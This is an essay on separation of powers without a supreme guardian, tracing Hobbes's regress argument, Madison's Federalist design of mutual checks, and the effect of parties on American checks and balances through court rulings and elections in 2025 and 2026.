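# Separation of powers without a supreme guardian, in governments and in companies

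## The problem of guarding the guardians and Madison's answer

Separation of powers is the division of a government's authority among several bodies, usually a legislature that makes laws, an executive that carries them out and a judiciary that applies them in disputes. These constitutions often also give each body some power over the others, an arrangement called checks and balances. For example, a president can veto a bill, and a senate can refuse an appointment. The best-known defender of checks and balances is James Madison, a Virginian delegate to the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 and later the country's fourth president. Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays signed "Publius", in which they urged New Yorkers to ratify the draft. Companies have since borrowed the idea of separating powers, with split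 boards, risk officers who report outside the ordinary chain of command, and pairs of chief executives.

Madison was answering the old question of who guards the guardians. There were other answers, and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had argued more than a century earlier that dividing power, as Madison proposed, could not work.

### The regress of oversight

A ruler might abuse power, so the citizens appoint a guard to watch the ruler. The guard now has power too, and might take bribes, ignore abuses or use the post for private ends, so the guard also needs a guard. The same reasons for suspicion apply to the second guard and to every guard after that, which creates an endless regress of oversight.

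The question "who will guard the guards themselves?" comes from a poem by the Roman satirist Juvenal about men who set guards over their wives. The economist Leonid Hurwicz treated it as a practical question about enforcing rules in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). No society has an infinite supply of guardians, so its capacity for guarding eventually runs out, even if each guardian watches several people. Hurwicz also described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors, so another layer of supervision would have added another person to pay.

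There are three ways to end the regress. One is a supreme custodian, a final authority that settles all disputes and answers to no one. Another is to trust in character. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon remarks that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz partly agreed. He thought there were a few people, whom he called intervenors, whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power to discipline the officials below them. But someone has to recognise such people and put them in office, and that person may be neither perceptive nor honest.

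The remaining way is a system of mutual checks, in which bodies of comparable standing can each block or expose the others. Hurwicz's smallest version has three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so the chain is finite and has no top. Hurwicz added the condition that the watching must produce honest behaviour. Three guards who agree to split the treasure would also fit his diagram, so the guards need a reason to report the guard they watch. The bribery story gives a possible example. Higher judicial officials eventually broke up the scheme with a sting operation. They were not elected, and Hurwicz did not assume they were unusually virtuous, but arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

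### Hobbes's case for a final judge

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after a civil war between king and Parliament, Hobbes used the regress to argue against limits on government. If the sovereign is subject to the civil laws, he argued, someone must be able to judge whether the sovereign has broken them and punish the breach, and that judge is the real sovereign. If the laws bind the judge too, a third authority must stand over the judge, "and so continually without end". Elsewhere in the book, he argued that people who want to reduce the sovereign's power must submit to a greater power able to limit it. Sparta's kings led the armies, but a board of magistrates called the ephors could limit the kings, so Hobbes considered the ephors sovereign.

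On this view, limiting the supreme custodian only moves the supreme custodian somewhere else. Hobbes also argued against dividing the powers of government, because they depend on one another. A sovereign who gives away the army has nobody to enforce his judgments in disputes, and one who gives away taxation cannot pay the army. In what many of his contemporaries called mixed monarchy, one assembly controls the money, a king commands, and laws need the consent of the king and two assemblies. Hobbes considered this "three independent factions" rather than a government. He thought that when the factions disagreed, either the state would go without money and good laws or they would fight. He blamed the English Civil War on the widespread opinion that power was divided among the King, the Lords and the Commons.

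The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* gives a clearer modern statement of the argument. If different bodies hold different parts of government and disagree, the result may be paralysis or war. If a government has limits, people will dispute whether it has overstepped them. Referring the dispute to another limited authority starts a regress, because that authority's limits can be disputed too, and referring it to an unlimited authority moves absolute power there. *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* (Bartelson 2011) quotes the twentieth-century political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who still held that two authorities cannot both be sovereign over the same territory.

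Hobbes himself raised the objection that a supreme custodian may behave badly, leaving subjects exposed to the "lusts and other irregular passions" of whoever rules them. He replied that the worst of this is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He therefore accepted a supreme custodian whom no one guards, which ends the regress.

Part of this argument is very strong. If two bodies disagree about the boundary between their powers and neither has the right to decide, something else has to settle the matter, and a defender of divided power needs to explain what that is. The step from there to a single sovereign is much weaker, because different disputes can end in different places. One body might have the last word on taxes and another on criminal trials. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* makes a similar reply to Hobbes's regress, arguing that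 systems like that of the United States may escape it if they are "determinately rule-governed". This reply depends heavily on the rules, and on officials who follow them even against their own interests.

Hobbes's own system has a similar problem. His subjects keep a right to resist when their lives are in danger, and their duty to obey lapses when the sovereign no longer protects them. If each subject decides whether the protection is good enough, the sovereign is not quite the final judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that some commentators regard this as the theory's critical weakness. Hobbes was also more confident than his evidence warranted. He cited the English war and the fall of the Roman republic, and he dismissed in advance any appeal to places where limited power had seemed to work, on the ground that making commonwealths depends on rules, as arithmetic and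 geometry do, and "not, as tennis play, on practice only". Madison took practice more seriously and went through the American state constitutions to see what had happened under each.

### Separating functions and giving each body a check

Opponents of the draft Constitution complained that it mixed the branches, when everyone agreed that liberty required keeping them apart. Madison, in *The Federalist 47* (1788), accepted the principle in a strong form. He wrote that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", whether the hands belonged to one person or many, and whether or not the people had elected them. But he denied that the principle forbids mixing the branches.

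Madison's opponents relied on Montesquieu, the French jurist who had held up England as the model of political liberty. But in England the king could refuse any law and appointed the judges, and one house of the legislature served as the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu must have accepted that the branches could have some "partial agency" in one another's work, and objected only to the same hands holding the *whole* power of two branches. The English king, for example, could stop a law but could not make one alone.

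Madison then reviewed eleven of the thirteen states, leaving out Rhode Island and Connecticut because their constitutions dated from before the Revolution. None had kept its branches wholly separate, even those that had declared the principle most emphatically. Maryland declared that the powers ought to be "forever separate and distinct" but let its legislature choose the executive. New York made no such declaration, and its governor, chancellor and supreme court judges sat together on a Council of Revision that reviewed legislation. The council had ten days to reject any bill or propose changes to it, and two thirds of each house could override it.

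The term "separation of powers" covers two ideas. One is separating functions, so that some people write the laws and others carry them out. The other is giving each body a check on the others, which means enough power over another body's task to stop it but not to perform it. The two ideas are in tension, because a body with no part in another's work would have no means of interfering when that other body misbehaved. Madison argued in *The Federalist 48* (1788) that unless the branches are connected and blended enough for each to have some constitutional control over the others, the separation will not last in practice.

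### Written limits, conventions and censors

Most of the states had carefully defined each branch's powers in writing, but Madison thought experience had shown that these "parchment barriers" were greatly overrated. Virginia's constitution stated that the three departments should be separate, yet Thomas Jefferson, who had been governor under it, reported that all the powers had ended up in the legislature. The governor and the judges depended on the legislators for their living, and some of them for staying in office, so they were unlikely to resist. If they did, the legislators could put their wishes into a statute, which bound the other branches. Jefferson added that 173 despots in a legislature would be as oppressive as a single despot.

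The other example was Pennsylvania, whose constitution provided for a Council of Censors. The council met in 1783 and 1784 to examine whether the branches had stayed within their limits. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, altered judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed, and taken over cases that belonged to the courts. The executive had broken the rules too. Madison blamed this partly on the war and partly on the executive's form, a council so large that no member felt personally responsible. Hamilton made a similar complaint about plural executives in *The Federalist 70*.

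Two wartime states, chosen by an advocate, are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and Hurwicz later stated it more exactly. A set of rules specifies the legal moves in a game and the consequences of each. The "true game" that people play also includes illegal moves. The rules hold only if the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones, and drafting the rules better doesn't change how attractive either kind is.

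That leaves Hobbes's question of who decides when branches quarrel over a boundary. Madison, in *The Federalist 49* (1788), was blunt about the problem. The departments are "perfectly co-ordinate", so none of them can claim a superior right to settle the limits of their powers. Jefferson had proposed asking the people. Whenever two of the three branches agreed, each by two thirds of its members, they could call a convention to correct breaches of the constitution. Madison granted that a road to the people should stay open for "great and extraordinary occasions", but he had several objections to using it routinely:

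- It gives no help to a branch when the other two have combined against it. An aggressive legislature would not even need a whole ally, because winning over a third of the members of one other branch would be enough to prevent the call.
- Every appeal implies that something is wrong with the government, and frequent appeals would wear away the respect that makes people obey it.
- Constitutional quarrels put to the whole public would stir up passions, and the parties of the day would decide them.
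- The legislators would usually win. They are numerous, they live among the voters, and the popularity that got them elected would get them elected to the convention as well, where they would judge their own conduct.

Madison considered this last objection the greatest. It is the regress again in a new setting, with the accused appointed as the guard.

A standing body of constitutional guardians is an alternative to occasional conventions. Pennsylvania had tried one, the Council of Censors, and Madison reviewed its record in *The Federalist 50* (1788). Several of its leading members had held high office during the years under review, and a modern editors' note counts fourteen former assemblymen among the members. The council split into two fixed parties, and the same members opposed each other on every question, even when the questions were unrelated. Madison knew of no instance in which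 the council's rulings had changed what the legislature did, and in one case the legislature rejected its reading of the constitution and prevailed.

Madison relied on this council's findings in one essay and dismissed the council in another, and he was open about why. He said its research proved that the constitution was being violated, but its example proved that such a council was useless as a remedy. The censors could investigate violations and announce them, but had no power to stop them.

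### Means and motives

Having set aside written limits, popular conventions and special guardians, Madison looked in *The Federalist 51* (1788) for a structure within the government that would make the branches keep one another in place. Its central requirement is to give the people who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". The means are legal powers, such as a veto. To supply the motives, Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and that the interest of the person must be tied to the rights of the office. A president whose influence and reputation rest on the powers of the presidency will defend those powers for selfish reasons, and the defence will tend to protect the public whether or not the president cares about the public.

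Madison's design divides power among separate bodies and gives the members of each the means and the personal motive to resist the others. It requires much less virtue than Plato did, but still some.

Madison supported this with two rules. The first is that each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Ideally the people would choose all of them through entirely separate channels. Madison made an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and, holding office permanently, would soon stop feeling indebted to whoever appointed them. The second rule is that the legislature should not be able to raise or cut the salaries of the president and the judges, because their independence in everything else would then be "merely nominal". Virginia had already given its legislature this kind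 of power over pay.

A hypothetical example shows how the parts work together. Suppose members of the House of Representatives want a law under which the president can dismiss the head of a government department only with a House committee's approval. The committee's members would gain a great deal, since every department head would have to keep them happy. But the bill also needs to pass the Senate. Senators already vote on whether to confirm the president's nominees, and giving a House committee the power to block dismissals would make that vote worth less. Some senators will oppose the bill for that reason alone, though it could still pass.

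The bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or send it back. If the president signs, he or she loses control over the people who carry out the president's programme, but voters will still blame the president when those people fail. The president therefore has a motive to resist the bill, and the veto provides the means. The veto is also a good example of partial agency, because the president can stop this bill but cannot enact a different one.

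Congress can now override the veto with two thirds of each house. If every seat is filled and everyone votes, that means 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. The president can therefore preserve the executive's power with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators. Senators who worry about their vote on confirmations are the most likely to help, because sustaining the veto protects the value of their own office as well as the president's. If the override fails, the bill dies and its sponsors must drop it or come back with something milder. If it succeeds, the bill becomes law, but the president can still challenge it in court or campaign against it at the next election.

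Nobody in this story ever had authority over the whole dispute. It ended because each participant ran out of legal moves and accepted it. The story also depends on senators caring about the Senate's standing, and a senator who cares more about party will weigh the choice differently.

### Dividing the strongest branch

Madison thought that in a republic "the legislative authority, necessarily, predominates", and he had explained why in *The Federalist 48*. The legislature's powers are broad and hard to define, so it can disguise an encroachment as ordinary lawmaking, whereas a president or a court that oversteps is easy to catch. It alone has access to the people's money, and it influences the pay of officials in the other branches. It is also large enough to feel the passions of a crowd but small enough to plan how to act on them.

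One strong branch and two weak ones would not stay balanced for long, whatever their motives. So Madison proposed to weaken the strong one, the legislature, by splitting it into two houses, elected in different ways and connected as little as their shared work allowed. Under the original Constitution, voters chose representatives for two years, and state legislatures chose senators for six. The weak executive also needed strengthening. Madison doubted that an absolute veto, which seemed the natural defense, would be either safe or sufficient. A president might not dare to use so drastic a power on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested instead a link between the president and the Senate, the weaker house of the legislature, that would give senators reason to defend the president's rights without deserting their own branch, as the 34 senators in the example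 do.

*On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Louisville, observes that a twenty-first-century reader may be surprised that Madison worried so much about the legislature, given how the presidency has grown. This weakens his forecast more than his method, which is to find the strongest body, divide it, and strengthen the weakest. The same method could be used to divide an executive. But it provides no way for the design to adjust itself when the balance of strength shifts after drafting.

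### The support outside the government

Madison's design has no supreme guardian inside the government, but it depends on voters outside it. He called dependence on the people "the primary controul on the government" and described all the internal checks as "auxiliary precautions". The threat of losing an election and having to leave office restrains officials in ways that a veto cannot.

Madison also considered placing a supreme custodian over society, a hereditary or self-appointed authority independent of the majority, and rejected it as "a precarious security". A power that answers to nobody might support the majority's unjust aims as readily as the minority's just claims, or it might turn on both. This is a direct reply to Hobbes, although Madison did not name him.

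But if the people are the final guard, who protects a minority from the people? The regress has reached the electorate, and Madison answered it with the same device as before. In a large and varied republic there are so many interests and sects that a majority will seldom form around an unjust plan. The states and the national government also watch each other, which he called "a double security". Hurwicz described a similar loop in his own terms. Voters act as third-level guardians when they remove the supervisors of corrupt officials, and the lowest officials in turn police the voters, so the chain bends round to meet itself. (Later economists built formal models of when voters actually gain from checks of this kind.)

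A follower of Hobbes could say that the people are then simply the sovereign under another name, and in one sense that is right. Madison himself called them "the only legitimate fountain of power". But they are an unusual supreme guardian, because they act mostly through elections at fixed dates, are rarely of one mind, and can't settle a dispute over a particular bill next week. Between elections, the system depends on officials accepting a failed override as final. Madison attributed that acceptance to opinion and to the respect a government acquires with age, rather than to ambition alone, which is why he was so reluctant to call conventions. Anyone who copies the design into a smaller body, such as a company, has to find substitutes for both the electorate and that inherited respect.

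### Four conditions for a working mutual check

Madison never set out his requirements as a list, but four can be drawn from the essays.

A body meant to check another needs *blocking power*, a legal power to stop a decision. As the Pennsylvania censors discovered, a right to advise, investigate or be informed does not provide that power.

The members of a body that can block another need a *motive to use that power*. They must stand to lose something personally, such as influence, reputation or a career, if the other body encroaches. Blocking is usually unpleasant and sometimes harms those who do it, and Madison expected even a president with an absolute veto to be reluctant to use it on ordinary occasions.

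*Separate selection* means that appointment, pay and removal do not depend on the body being checked. Madison's discussion of judges suggests that the three don't matter equally. He could accept judges appointed by another branch, as long as nobody could later dismiss them at will or cut off their pay. Dependence that lasts throughout a term of office does more harm than gratitude for the appointment.

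The last and vaguest condition is *comparable strength*. Madison asked only that the means of defence be "commensurate to the danger of attack", and gave no way of measuring either. Even if the bodies themselves don't change, the condition can fail when two of them join forces. Madison raised this problem with Jefferson's plan for conventions, but his own plan doesn't fully solve it, because a president and a Congress who want the same thing can do a good deal to weaken a court.

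## The American branches after parties formed

Madison's design relies on his prediction that officeholders will defend the powers of their office because their own standing depends on them. He made it before the United States had national parties. Within a few years there were two, and Madison had helped Thomas Jefferson organise one of them. Members of a party tend to win and lose elections together, even when they serve in different branches, so a senator may have more reason to help a president of the same party than to resist one.

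### Why careers follow the party

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes turned this into a general challenge to Madison in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). They pointed out that Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, wanted to tie an officeholder's interest to the rights of the office but never explained what would tie a legislator's interest to the power of Congress.

Members of Congress mostly want to keep their seats and pass laws they believe in, and neither requires a strong Congress. Few voters choose a representative for defending Congress against the White House. A member who defends it takes the risk alone, but all 535 members share the benefit. The party affects a member's career much more directly, because its leaders influence who gets campaign money and committee seats, and a popular president helps everyone on the same ticket.

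Presidents can also intervene in their own party's primaries. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026), Donald Trump backed the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, against John Cornyn, a sitting Republican senator, in 2026. Paxton won the nomination and then lost the general election to a Democrat. Other Republican senators could see that a president can help end a senator's career, though Cornyn was not being punished for defending the Senate against Trump, since he had not made a career of doing so.

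The presidency is different because one person holds the office and nearly all of its power. Madison's prediction therefore fits presidents better than legislators, which is a problem for a design that needs each branch to resist the other.

Levinson and Pildes concluded that how hard Congress checks a president depends on which party controls it. Under unified government, when one party holds the presidency and both houses, the majority in Congress keeps all its legal powers but has little reason to use them against the president. Under divided government, when another party controls at least one house, that party has a strong reason to use them. Justice Robert Jackson had already written in 1952, in the Supreme Court case over President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, that party loyalties extend a president's control into the other branches. Levinson and Pildes suggested giving the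 opposition party powers of its own, such as a right to open investigations, so that some check would remain under unified government.

A check that depends on party differs somewhat from the one Madison described. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) distinguishes between members who protect Congress's power as members of Congress and members who simply oppose a president of the other party. It treats "situational constitutionalists", who invoke limits on presidential power only when the other side is in office, as a sign that the separation of powers has broken down. Opposition leaders who expect to win the presidency soon, for example, may attack a president's policies but leave the president's powers alone, because they'll want those powers themselves.

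### Laws and investigations under divided government

The political scientist David Mayhew had already compared unified and divided government from 1946 to 1990 in *Divided We Govern* (1991). He identified 267 major laws, using journalists' year-end reviews and the later judgments of policy specialists. Congress passed an average of 12.8 of them per two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government. This is good evidence against Hobbes's prediction that divided power leads to paralysis, but the count leaves out laws that Congress needed and failed to pass. Sarah Binder later counted failed proposals as well and found more deadlock under divided government.

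Mayhew also counted congressional investigations of alleged executive misconduct, including only those that reached the front page of the *New York Times* on at least 20 days. He found 31 in those 44 years, and they were no more common under divided government, which contradicts the party account.

In *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008), Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz used several measures of investigative activity and found that divided government increases it. David Parker and Matthew Dull reached the same conclusion from investigations between 1947 and 2004, measuring their number, their length in days and the number of pages the committees published. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), they found that investigations were more frequent and longer under divided government, and more intense when the parties in Congress were further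 apart. In *Divided government matters* (2010), Parker presented this as directly contradicting Mayhew.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Mayhew's threshold leaves only 31 cases across unified and divided government, so a few scandals more or less under either could hide a real difference. It also gives a probe that barely qualified the same weight as Watergate, the investigation that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Measures based on hearings, days or pages include the routine oversight that never makes the front page, which is the work a majority is freest to neglect.

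The period also matters, because for much of the time Mayhew studied, the parties were loose coalitions, and committees run by a president's own party sometimes investigated him. An analysis on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, cites the inquiries into Lyndon Johnson's military interventions in the Dominican Republic and Vietnam. Once the parties polarised, a president's allies had almost no incentive to investigate, and inquiries multiplied under divided government and stalled under unified government. Mayhew could therefore be right about the big scandals of his period, while the later studies are a better guide to Congress now.

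The Seventeenth Amendment, which in 1913 moved the choice of senators from state legislatures to voters, allows a cleaner test. The Senate's powers stayed the same, and voters elected the House as before, so the House is a useful comparison. According to *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, the amendment "dramatically increased" the Senate's tendency to investigate under divided government. If attachment to the office were senators' main motive for investigating, a new electorate should have made little difference.

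Party explains only part of this. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) argue that legislators gain most from oversight when the branches disagree about policy. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, a later study of House committees by Parker and Dull, covers the same years and finds fewer investigations by committees that mainly distribute benefits to members' districts.

Holding more investigations does not necessarily make them better. Paul Light listed the 100 most significant investigations of executive breakdowns between 1945 and 2012 for a book and a paper published by Brookings (2016). He concluded that divided government did not hinder good investigations and was not the main source of bad ones, and that other factors better predicted quality and impact.

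An investigation also cannot block anything by itself, as the Pennsylvania censors found. It works mainly by hurting a president politically. In *Investigating the President* (2014), Kriner and Eric Schickler matched more than 3,500 investigative hearings with polls from 1953 to 2006, and estimated that 20 extra days of hearings in a month lowered a president's approval by about 2.5 percentage points. Unlike the censors, the investigators belong to a body that can then refuse money or reject a nominee.

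### Resistance from inside the president's party

Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars who focus on parties instead of Madison's branches have overlooked conflict within each party. That conflict matters because, if only the other party checked a president, the legislature would provide no check under unified government. American parties are porous, and their leaders cannot fully control candidates and factions. Elinson thinks this has helped protect the constitutional system. He also argues that partisanship is not a fixed trait of individual politicians, because rules and procedures make it easier or harder for members to break with their party on a particular question.

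During his fight with the Supreme Court, Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress in 1937 to let him add up to six justices. His fellow Democrats held about three quarters of the Senate, but many of them joined the 70 to 20 vote that sent the bill back to committee, where it died.

Elinson's emphasis on procedure helps to explain what happened to Trump's tariffs in 2025. Trump had imposed them by declaring national emergencies, and federal law allows either house to force a vote on ending one. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to end the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. But the House majority had adopted rules under which days of the session did not count towards the deadline for a vote, so House Republicans who disliked the tariffs had no chance to vote against them. *Party divisions and separation of powers* (2020) had described how majority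 leaders use the agenda to keep issues that divide their party off the floor, and had argued that lawyers tend to underrate the constitutional importance of such rules.

Dissenters sometimes bypass the leadership. A discharge petition lets 218 House members force a bill to the floor. In November 2025 four Republicans and all the Democrats used one to force a vote on a bill requiring the Justice Department to publish its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump had opposed the effort for months but gave way once the petition had enough signatures. The House then passed the bill 427 to 1, and he signed it. One of the four Republicans, Marjorie Taylor Greene, lost Trump's endorsement and resigned in January 2026. The episode supports Elinson on the importance of procedure, and Levinson and Pildes on the consequences of defying a party's leader.

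In an earlier draft, Elinson raised a second objection to the party account. Divided government has become more common and the parties more hostile, so if the account were right, Congress should have become more combative. Instead, Elinson wrote, setting a majority of one party against a president of the other "has yet to yield a sustained defense of legislative prerogatives". This is a serious problem if the aim is to protect Congress's powers, but less serious if the aim is to expose misconduct, because divided government does seem to encourage Congress to do that.

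### Who should settle the boundary

When the other branches do not resist a president, or resist and lose, the dispute often goes to the Supreme Court. The justices have also overturned arrangements that Congress and a president had agreed on. Bowie and Renan (2022) argue in *The Separation-Of-Powers Counterrevolution* that overturning such arrangements is a comparatively new practice and that the Court should stop doing it.

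After the Civil War, Congress passed statutes to stop President Andrew Johnson from obstructing its programme of racial equality in the South, including one that required the Senate's consent before he fired most officials. Johnson broke that law, partly to get the Supreme Court to rule on it. Congress impeached him, and the Senate came close to convicting him. The Court did not strike down a congressional limit on a president's control of the executive until *Myers v. United States* in 1926. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote the opinion.

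Bowie and Renan want statutes to settle the boundaries between Congress and the president. They think a decision made through the whole legislative process is more representative than the opinion of five judges, and easier to change. A president who thinks a bill invades presidential powers can veto it, but must obey it if it becomes law.

When a president breaks a statute and someone harmed by the breach sues, Bowie and Renan would still have courts enforce the statute and refuse to accept the president's excuse that it is unconstitutional. If the judges declined to decide because the question is political, the president would win by default.

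One of their examples is the legislative veto, which let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. Herbert Hoover proposed it in exchange for authority to reorganise federal agencies, and by the early 1980s it appeared in nearly 200 statutes. The Court declared it unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress had reserved a similar power to end national emergencies without the president's agreement. After *Chadha*, it replaced that power with a resolution that the president can veto. This made the Senate's 2025 tariff vote much weaker, because even if the House had agreed, Congress would probably have had to override a veto.

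A strong argument on the other side is that, under unified government, an agreement between Congress and the president may be an agreement between members of one party, with nobody bargaining for the legislature. Later majorities cannot easily undo it, because a president who has gained power by statute can veto the bill that would take it back. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on a related worry in 2026, when he repeated the warning in *Chadha* against letting the political branches amend the constitutional design by agreement. Bowie and Renan concede that their approach cannot protect democracy from representatives who do not believe in it.

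Some scholars would therefore give courts a larger role in these disputes. *Litigating the Separation of Powers* (Beske, 2022) argues that government institutions should be able to bring certain claims themselves, partly because private individuals will struggle to present some of them. Roisman (2024) proposes that courts decide these disputes much as they already decide individual rights cases, by asking whether one branch has infringed another's power and, if so, whether a sufficiently strong governmental interest justifies the infringement.

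But Ahdout points out that judges are not mere arbiters in these cases, because their own power is at stake. Katz (2025) calls the recent rulings "separation-of-powers Lochnerism", after the 1905 case in which the Court struck down a New York labour law by relying on a right to contract that appears nowhere in the Constitution. Aileen Kavanagh offers a gentler alternative in a book that Tushnet (2024) reviews. Kavanagh treats courts and the political branches as collaborators who need no ultimate winner, and separates their daily work from occasional showdowns. The United States had several showdowns in 2025 and 2026.

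### Money, tariffs and dismissals in 2025 and 2026

Madison expected the legislature to dominate, and a main reason was its control of money. In 1974, after Nixon refused to spend funds that Congress had appropriated, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act. It lets a president propose cancelling an appropriation and withhold the money for 45 days of session. If Congress doesn't pass a bill approving the cancellation in that time, the government has to release the money. Republicans in Congress used the procedure in July 2025 to cancel about $9 billion that Trump wanted cut.

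At the end of August 2025 Trump proposed cancelling another $4.9 billion, all of it for foreign aid and international organisations. The fiscal year would end on 30 September, before the 45 days ran out, and authority to spend much of the money would lapse with it. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected that cancelling funds without congressional approval broke the law, but Congress did not stop him. Aid organisations sued, and a district judge ordered the government to commit the funds. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order for $4 billion of the funds, with three justices dissenting. The majority said the government had sufficiently shown that the 1974 Act prevents private parties from bringing such a suit, but that this was not a final ruling. The money lapsed a few days later.

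The 1974 Act gives one official in the legislative branch, the comptroller general, a right to sue, but the comptroller general did not sue in time to save this money. The result is close to what Bowie and Renan feared from judicial abstention. A president acted against the apparent purpose of a statute, and nobody who came to court could enforce the statute.

Trump, however, lost the tariff case. He had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. He used it to put a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Roberts wrote that the Constitution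 gives the taxing power to Congress, and that the administration could not point to any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax.

Trump had appointed two of the six, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. Their votes fit Madison's expectation that permanent tenure would make judges independent of whoever appointed them.

Trump obeyed the ruling but worked around it. The government had collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs that the Court struck down, and within hours the administration imposed replacements under Section 122 of a 1974 trade law, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Section 122 caps tariffs at 15% and allows them for only 150 days unless Congress extends them. Tariffs under other statutes also survived, including those on many Chinese goods (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Court had therefore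 stopped Trump from claiming unlimited power over tariffs, but he could still impose them within the limits of several other laws.

In the dispute over dismissals, a fired official went to court and lost. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Congress had allowed presidents to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to let her do her job. The Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case.

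On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the protection was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. Roberts reasoned that voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch only if the president can remove those who run it. He quoted Madison, who told the first Congress in 1789 that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" the power of removal. Roberts also thought that "independent" agencies tend to become more dependent on Congress. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had also fired Democratic members of other agencies.

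Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried about its consequences. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules, judge disputes and enforce the law, perhaps assuming that no president would control them. A president can now effectively exercise all three powers through the same commissioners, which is close to the accumulation of powers that Madison called tyranny. Gorsuch asked how Congress would respond, "if realistically it can". His doubt is reasonable, because the president can veto any bill Congress passes in response.

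The Court did not extend the rule to the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, it left in place an order that kept one of the bank's governors, Lisa Cook, in office while she challenged her dismissal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the administration did not let her argue her case before Trump fired her. Cook could still lose. Roberts wrote that whether Trump can remove her for cause "will depend in part on the underlying facts" (quoted in Ballotpedia).

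### How final the Supreme Court is

These cases make the Court look a little like Hobbes's final judge. In *Slaughter*, the majority gave no weight to the decades in which dozens of agencies had worked under similar protections with the consent of Congress and successive presidents. Only a constitutional amendment or a later Court can reverse a ruling that rests on the Constitution. The tariff decision is less final because it interpreted a statute, and Congress could pass a new one that grants the power explicitly.

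Still, the Court is not a supreme custodian in the full sense. It can decide only disputes brought by someone with a right to sue, as the foreign-aid case showed. Presidents and senators choose its members, and Congress can change its size and much of its jurisdiction. Roosevelt's plan failed, but it was a real threat. According to an adviser whom Gorsuch quotes, the 1935 FTC ruling may have done more than any other decision that year to provoke the plan.

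The Court also depends on officials to carry out its judgments, especially when it rules against a president. After *Slaughter*, Trump did not have to do anything because the commissioner was already out of office, whereas officials had to stop collecting the money after the tariff ruling. A Court that usually rules for presidents therefore seldom tests how far they will obey it, and their compliance during such a period is weaker evidence of its strength than it looks. The tariff ruling is better evidence, because it went against one of Trump's main policies and he changed the legal basis for his tariffs rather than ignoring the ruling.

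### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). The result gives Congress a new motive to check Trump. As of early December 2026 he still faces the old Congress, because the new one takes office in January 2027.

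The new majorities will control the committees, which can issue subpoenas and hold hearings. The Senate can reject Trump's nominees, and either house can refuse to pass a spending bill. But Democrats are about 35 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and up to 13 short in the Senate, so they would need many Republican votes to repeal a tariff law or end an emergency over Trump's objection.

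Some of the Republicans most likely to help check the president will no longer be in Congress. Collins, who had objected to the withheld foreign aid and voted against the tariffs, lost her seat in Maine to a Democrat, Newsroom America reports. Members who break with their party often represent closely contested places, where a swing against the president can unseat them as well as loyalists. The same election can therefore strengthen the opposition's check on the president while weakening the check from within the president's own party.

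Levinson and Pildes would expect many more investigations in 2027, and the evidence since Mayhew suggests they would be right. It is harder to predict whether the new majority will defend Congress itself. For example, it could refuse to pass a budget without tighter rules against presidents withholding appropriated money. But those rules would also bind the next Democratic president, so Democrats who hope to win the White House in 2028 have a reason to leave them out.

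## When voters gain from checks and when they vote them away

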